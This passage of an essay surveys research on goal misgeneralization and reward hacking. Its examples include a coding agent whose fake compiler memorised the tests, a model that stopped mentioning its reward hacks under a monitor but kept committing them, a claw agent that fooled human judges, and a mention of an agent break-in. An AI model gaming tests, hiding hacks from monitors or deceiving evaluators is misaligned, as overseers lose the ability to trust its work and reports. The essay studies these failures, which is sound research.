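An old thesis or bug report could change this judgement considerably. If somebody moved an agent's goal before September 2019 and noted that the agent was still competent, both estimates should rise. Messages between Procgen's designers might also help. If the designers noticed that the coin never moved and decided that this did not matter, practitioners would seem less likely to have run the test on their own.

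Later papers are harder to interpret. If reinforcement-learning researchers regularly reported the same distinction without drawing on the CoinRun experiment or alignment writing, that would suggest they could have reached it independently. Finding few such papers would be weaker evidence that they couldn't have, because, as Clancy points out, the people best able to rediscover something usually hear about it first and work on something else.

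### The coin without the benchmark

Alignment researchers may also have depended on mainstream practitioners, who built the Procgen benchmark they used. But the researchers did not need Procgen to think of the experiment, since Hubinger and Barnett published their maze designs in late September 2019, before Procgen appeared that December.

Langosco and colleagues did need something like Procgen to carry out the experiment. They named two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the environment changes, and there must be a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. A proxy is easy to arrange, for example by fixing the position of a coin, but varied training takes more work, and Procgen supplied it. The team also adapted Procgen's maze game for the experiment with cheese, and its game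 Heist for the one with keys and chests.

Alignment researchers would almost certainly (around 95 per cent) have demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a trained agent by about 2023 without Procgen. An older version of CoinRun already existed, and Shah and colleagues built their examples with monsters and trees without Procgen. The simple grid in which Langosco and colleagues checked their definition would not have been enough, because it involved no trained agent. Evidence that the team had first tried and failed to build its own environments would lower the estimate.

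Without a public benchmark, however, critics could more easily have dismissed the demonstration as rigged.

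## What the theory added and what it cost

Even if practitioners would eventually have found these failures, alignment theorists may have described them more usefully. The older terms "shortcut" and "bug" were already helpful, since engineers knew to test for shortcuts under changed conditions and to fix bugs. Alignment theorists added a distinction between a system's goals and its capabilities, an expectation that failures will do more harm as systems become more capable, and a search for links between failures, such as reward hacking and deception. These additions are useful only if they lead people to expect something that the older terms would not.

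### Why a better planner can do worse

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) credits Paul Christiano with an early version of the division. In 2018 he distinguished "benign" failures, in which an agent stops acting capably, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues something unintended.

PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, uses one learned model to predict where a series of actions would lead and another to estimate the reward along the way. It compares many possible series before it acts. Engineers could improve the predictions without improving the reward estimates. This matters because, as Ngo and colleagues warned, better predictions can help a planning agent reach a wrong goal more efficiently.

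Suppose the school robot plans in this way and has learned to value putting loose paper in the bin, from training in which all the loose paper was litter. Then an art class leaves its drawings on the floor to dry. The robot picks up 20 per cent of the sheets it goes for when its predictions are poor and 90 per cent when they are better, so better predictions lead it to bin more litter and also to destroy more drawings.

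If c is the share of sheets it manages to pick up, p the share that are drawings, and w the harm of losing a drawing compared with the benefit of binning a piece of litter, the robot's average value per sheet is

c(1 − p − wp)

Better predictions raise c, which moves the total further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. If losing a drawing is nine times as bad as binning litter is good, the total is negative when more than a tenth of the sheets are drawings. Above that share, each improvement in the robot's predictions does more harm, but an engineer who tests the robot only on litter will see only the improvement.

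An engineer who thought of the failure as a "shortcut" would expect trouble with the drawings, but not that a better planner would make it worse. However, this argument concerns a hypothetical agent, and many networks have no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues therefore proposed more broadly that a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They considered it an open question how far ordinary networks do this. The CoinRun agent, for example, may have had only a habit of running right.

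*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason to expect the division to matter for other agents too. It cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which stays capable when its environment changes must have learned how that environment works. An agent can learn this from varied experience because there is a single right answer, but two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. The paper proves that training in an environment where this happens may produce an agent that is capable everywhere but pursues the wrong goal.

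Some improvements may reduce both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that consider possible targets and try to reach them, and proposes making these agents better at judging which targets they can reach. According to the paper, this makes an agent more competent and also less likely to favour a bad target. The paper calls the division between goals and capabilities a sensible abstraction but says it did not start from it. The reported result is compatible with Ngo and colleagues' argument, since they claimed only that better capabilities can make a wrong goal more harmful, not that they always do.

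### Does the harm grow with capability?

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems exploit faulty rewards more. When Pan and colleagues enlarged their agents' networks, the true reward fell for five of nine faulty rewards. They also increased capability in other ways. In the traffic task, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the epidemic task, the true reward fell slightly when more testing gave the agent better information.

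One of the exceptions shows that a faulty reward is harmless when greater skill raises the true reward as well as the proxy. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game *Riverraid* for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints.

Coding models seem at first to contradict the prediction. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, the largest of which was an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of the individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a user would. For a database, a visible test might sort records into groups, and a hidden test might do so while also combining two tables. If s_val and s_test are the shares of visible and hidden tests that a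 program passes, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Longer programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues counted every positive gap as reward hacking. That description clearly fits one agent, which wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But other programs failed because their features worked separately but not together, which can also happen to an honest programmer with limited skill. The weaker models' larger gaps may therefore partly reflect incompetence. The benchmark would be more informative if it separated wrong goals from lack of skill, as alignment theorists recommend.

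*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for coding models, found no significant change in reward hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. But the benchmark's problems stayed the same, so models may now be hacking on harder problems instead. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this, because most of the five models it tested hacked more on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the behaviour persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so greater size does not reliably remove it.

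These benchmarks mostly measure how often models hack, whereas the prediction is about how much harm they do. Suppose a weak model hacks one task in ten and wastes an hour each time, for an average loss of 0.1 hours per task. A stronger model hacks only one task in a hundred but causes 100 hours of damage each time, so its average is one hour per task, ten times as much. Much weaker agents could hardly have caused harm like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

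It also matters whether capable systems fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model makes consistently, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. For example, a robot that always parks three metres to the right of its mark has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A robot that parks three metres to the left or right at random has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance.

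The models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI would be more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That would be evidence against the most worrying version of the prediction, but it has limits. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time without having a goal, so bias is only a rough sign of one. Hägele and colleagues believed their tasks were scored correctly, but they worried that more capable models would mostly make consistent errors where the training objective itself is wrong, as it is in reward hacking.

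### Links to deception

Ngo and colleagues expected some fixes for reward hacking to make it harder to see, whereas an engineer who treats each hack as a separate bug expects every fix to leave fewer of them. Ngo and colleagues argued that more capable models would develop situational awareness, the ability to use facts about themselves and their circumstances, such as which behaviour their supervisors check. A model with this ability could behave well most of the time and exploit its reward only when it predicted that nobody would notice. Penalising the hacks that people notice would then favour hacks that are harder to detect.

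A system can mislead people without any awareness of its own situation. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment that used human feedback to train an agent to grasp a ball with a claw. The agent instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the people judging it rewarded what looked like a successful grasp. By 2023 a version of GPT-4 could correctly answer 85 per cent of the questions Ngo and colleagues asked it about matters such as its architecture and training, though this does not show that it would use the knowledge to avoid detection.

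OpenAI's experiment with a monitor, described earlier, tested the prediction more directly. The penalised model stopped mentioning its hacks but kept committing most of them. This fits what Ngo and colleagues expected, although the model may simply have learned not to write certain things.

The evidence for a link between hacking and misbehaviour in general is weaker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Taylor and co-authors, in which training on minor hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Given the conflicting results from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the MATS fellows, no one can claim much more than that such behaviour sometimes follows. But an engineer who thought of the hacks as bugs would have had little reason to look for such a link.

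### Describing the failures without goals

Some safety researchers think that talking about goals adds little. Nobody can observe a system's goal directly, and the system may not really have one. People care about how it behaves. On this view, a system that behaves well in a situation is aligned in that situation, and the useful question is whether it will also behave well in others.

This description can even cover deception. If a system behaves well under supervision and badly without it, the end of supervision is a distribution shift, like a new hospital or a moved coin, and the good behaviour has failed to generalize. Engineers can study this failure by changing the situation and observing how the system behaves, without first working out the system's goals.

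In one research agenda based on this view, researchers study how agents can recognise unfamiliar situations and how they should respond, such as by asking for help or taking a safe default action. In their tests on CoinRun and the maze, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. Those methods may have missed the moved coin because it looks like an ordinary coin.

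The same agenda defends describing systems by their goals as well as their behaviour. It distinguishes a system that tries to be safe and fails from one that does not try. The two might do equal damage in a given test, but more skill would help the first be safe and could make the second more dangerous.

Attributing a goal to a system can also be a compact way to predict its behaviour. Saying that the mouse heads for the corner predicts where it will go, even in mazes it has never seen, whereas saying that its behaviour fails to generalize when the cheese moves does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a related distinction between shortcut policies, which are rules for acting, such as always moving right, and shortcut reward functions, which are standards for judging results, such as being in the corner. An agent might meet such a standard by many different routes. Both concepts describe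 behaviour, so researchers can use them without claiming to know what happens inside the network.

### Duplicated work and loaded words

A separate vocabulary has drawbacks. One safety researcher has accused colleagues of working in isolation and of renaming and repeating research that others had already done, mainly in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. For example, a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated features. Mainstream machine learning researchers had been writing about this as "entanglement" since 2012, and the safety community later studied it as "polysemanticity" and "superposition". According to the critic, the early safety papers barely discussed the older research, and the new terms left two groups working on the same problem without learning enough from each other.

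The critic made similar complaints about methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out by hand what program a network is running, which resembles program synthesis, an established field with its own textbooks. Detecting a deceptive model seemed almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that somebody plants by corrupting the training data. The critic had heard people in the safety community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

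Other researchers defended the renaming. They argued that nobody sees everything that follows from an idea, so restating it can reveal something new. Two groups often study the same subject under different names, and each may notice what the other misses. One defender would not call the newer work a repetition without seeing an older paper with the same arguments and similar experiments. Another objected that deception is harder to define than a trojan, because it depends partly on how the system reasons and doesn't have to produce strikingly different behaviour.

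The defenders are right that a shared topic does not prove duplication, but that does not excuse ignoring earlier methods. The charge of ignoring them applies less to the CoinRun experiment than to interpretability research. Langosco and colleagues credited earlier research on proxies, used a standard benchmark, and distinguished two failures that research on generalization had usually counted together.

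A second safety researcher warned that suggestive names can make unproved conclusions seem obvious. In ordinary speech a reward is something a person wants, but in reinforcement learning it is only a training signal. Someone who confuses the two may assume that a trained agent will want reward, though nobody has shown this. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching coins but learned to run past them. The words "goal" and "optimizer" carry similar risks, because they suggest that a system plans even when its behaviour could be a habit. The researcher thought that much of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI depended on such confusions.

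Colleagues agreed that the words mislead beginners but disputed that the case for risk depends on them. They said that in at least one well-known argument, a reader could replace "reward" with "whatever training reinforced" and the argument would still hold. Others pointed out that mainstream researchers, not alignment theorists, had coined many of the misleading terms. Several recommended working through each argument with a concrete example to see whether it relied on the ordinary meaning of a word.

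### Too much translation

Ngo came to think that alignment researchers had paid too much attention to mainstream machine learning, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about isolation. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he argues that the two communities used different basic concepts and that translating between them was slow and often harmful. Mainstream researchers raised objections that seemed trivial to alignment researchers, and they seldom worked out the consequences of the ideas they did accept.

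His example of a harmful translation is "goal misgeneralization". Like the critics mentioned earlier, he thinks "correct generalization" has no clear definition. He also now thinks less of his own paper with Chan and Mindermann, which was mainly meant to explain alignment ideas in the language of deep learning.

Some history supports Ngo's view. Mainstream researchers used to think of goals as something engineers set through a reward, which left little room for the idea of instructing an AI in plain English. Language models made that idea ordinary. They also led mainstream researchers to discuss situational awareness, which was once an alignment concept.

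But he concedes that mainstream researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be precise and to build on existing work. He is also less sure about one translation, "out-of-context reasoning", which seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments. His objection to the name "goal misgeneralization" is reasonable, but the translation made the idea testable. Researchers turned an argument about inner alignment into an experiment in which they trained an agent, moved the coin and counted the failures, and even researchers who rejected the theory could check the results.

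### What mainstream machine learning supplied

Alignment theorists had described wrong goals without saying how to measure them, and much of what they later used came from other fields. Procgen provided varied game levels, and Hägele and colleagues adapted a way of breaking down error that researchers had applied to classifiers by 1996. One of the more promising remedies for goal misgeneralization also came from mainstream research.

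The remedy starts from regret, the difference between the best score an agent could get on a level and the score it actually gets. For a policy π on level θ, with V for the expected score, regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In 1951, Leonard Savage wrote about minimising the largest regret. A method published in 2020 keeps choosing training levels on which the agent has high regret. Its supporters hoped it would make agents learn faster and become more capable in new situations. The method is not wholly independent of alignment research, since Russell was one of its seven authors.

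Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, to address the learning of wrong goals. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average may produce this mouse. But an algorithm that selects mazes with high regret will choose those where the cheese has moved, because the mouse may lose a full point there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose largest regret is close to the minimum possible cannot do badly by pursuing the wrong goal, as long as the new situations are among those the algorithm can choose.

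The experiments partly matched the proof. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek the cheese only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of the mazes. With every version of the regret method, 1 per cent was enough. If no training maze separates the cheese from the corner, the algorithm has no such maze to select, but a version that could create them by editing other mazes still prevented the failure.

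Regret is hard to use in practice mainly because it depends on the best possible score, which engineers seldom know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated that score from the best one the agent had achieved on a level. This worked badly in a maze with keys and chests, where agents rarely got a high score by luck. The most flexible version of the method did worse there than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best scores exactly, the same version worked well in all three environments, even when revealing levels were very rare.

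These results also bear on the planner argument. Researchers had promoted the method partly as a way to improve capabilities, and it also reduced the pursuit of wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding the rare levels that expose a wrong goal, so the method could improve as the danger grows. But it relies on a correct reward in those levels, and they acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in just such cases.
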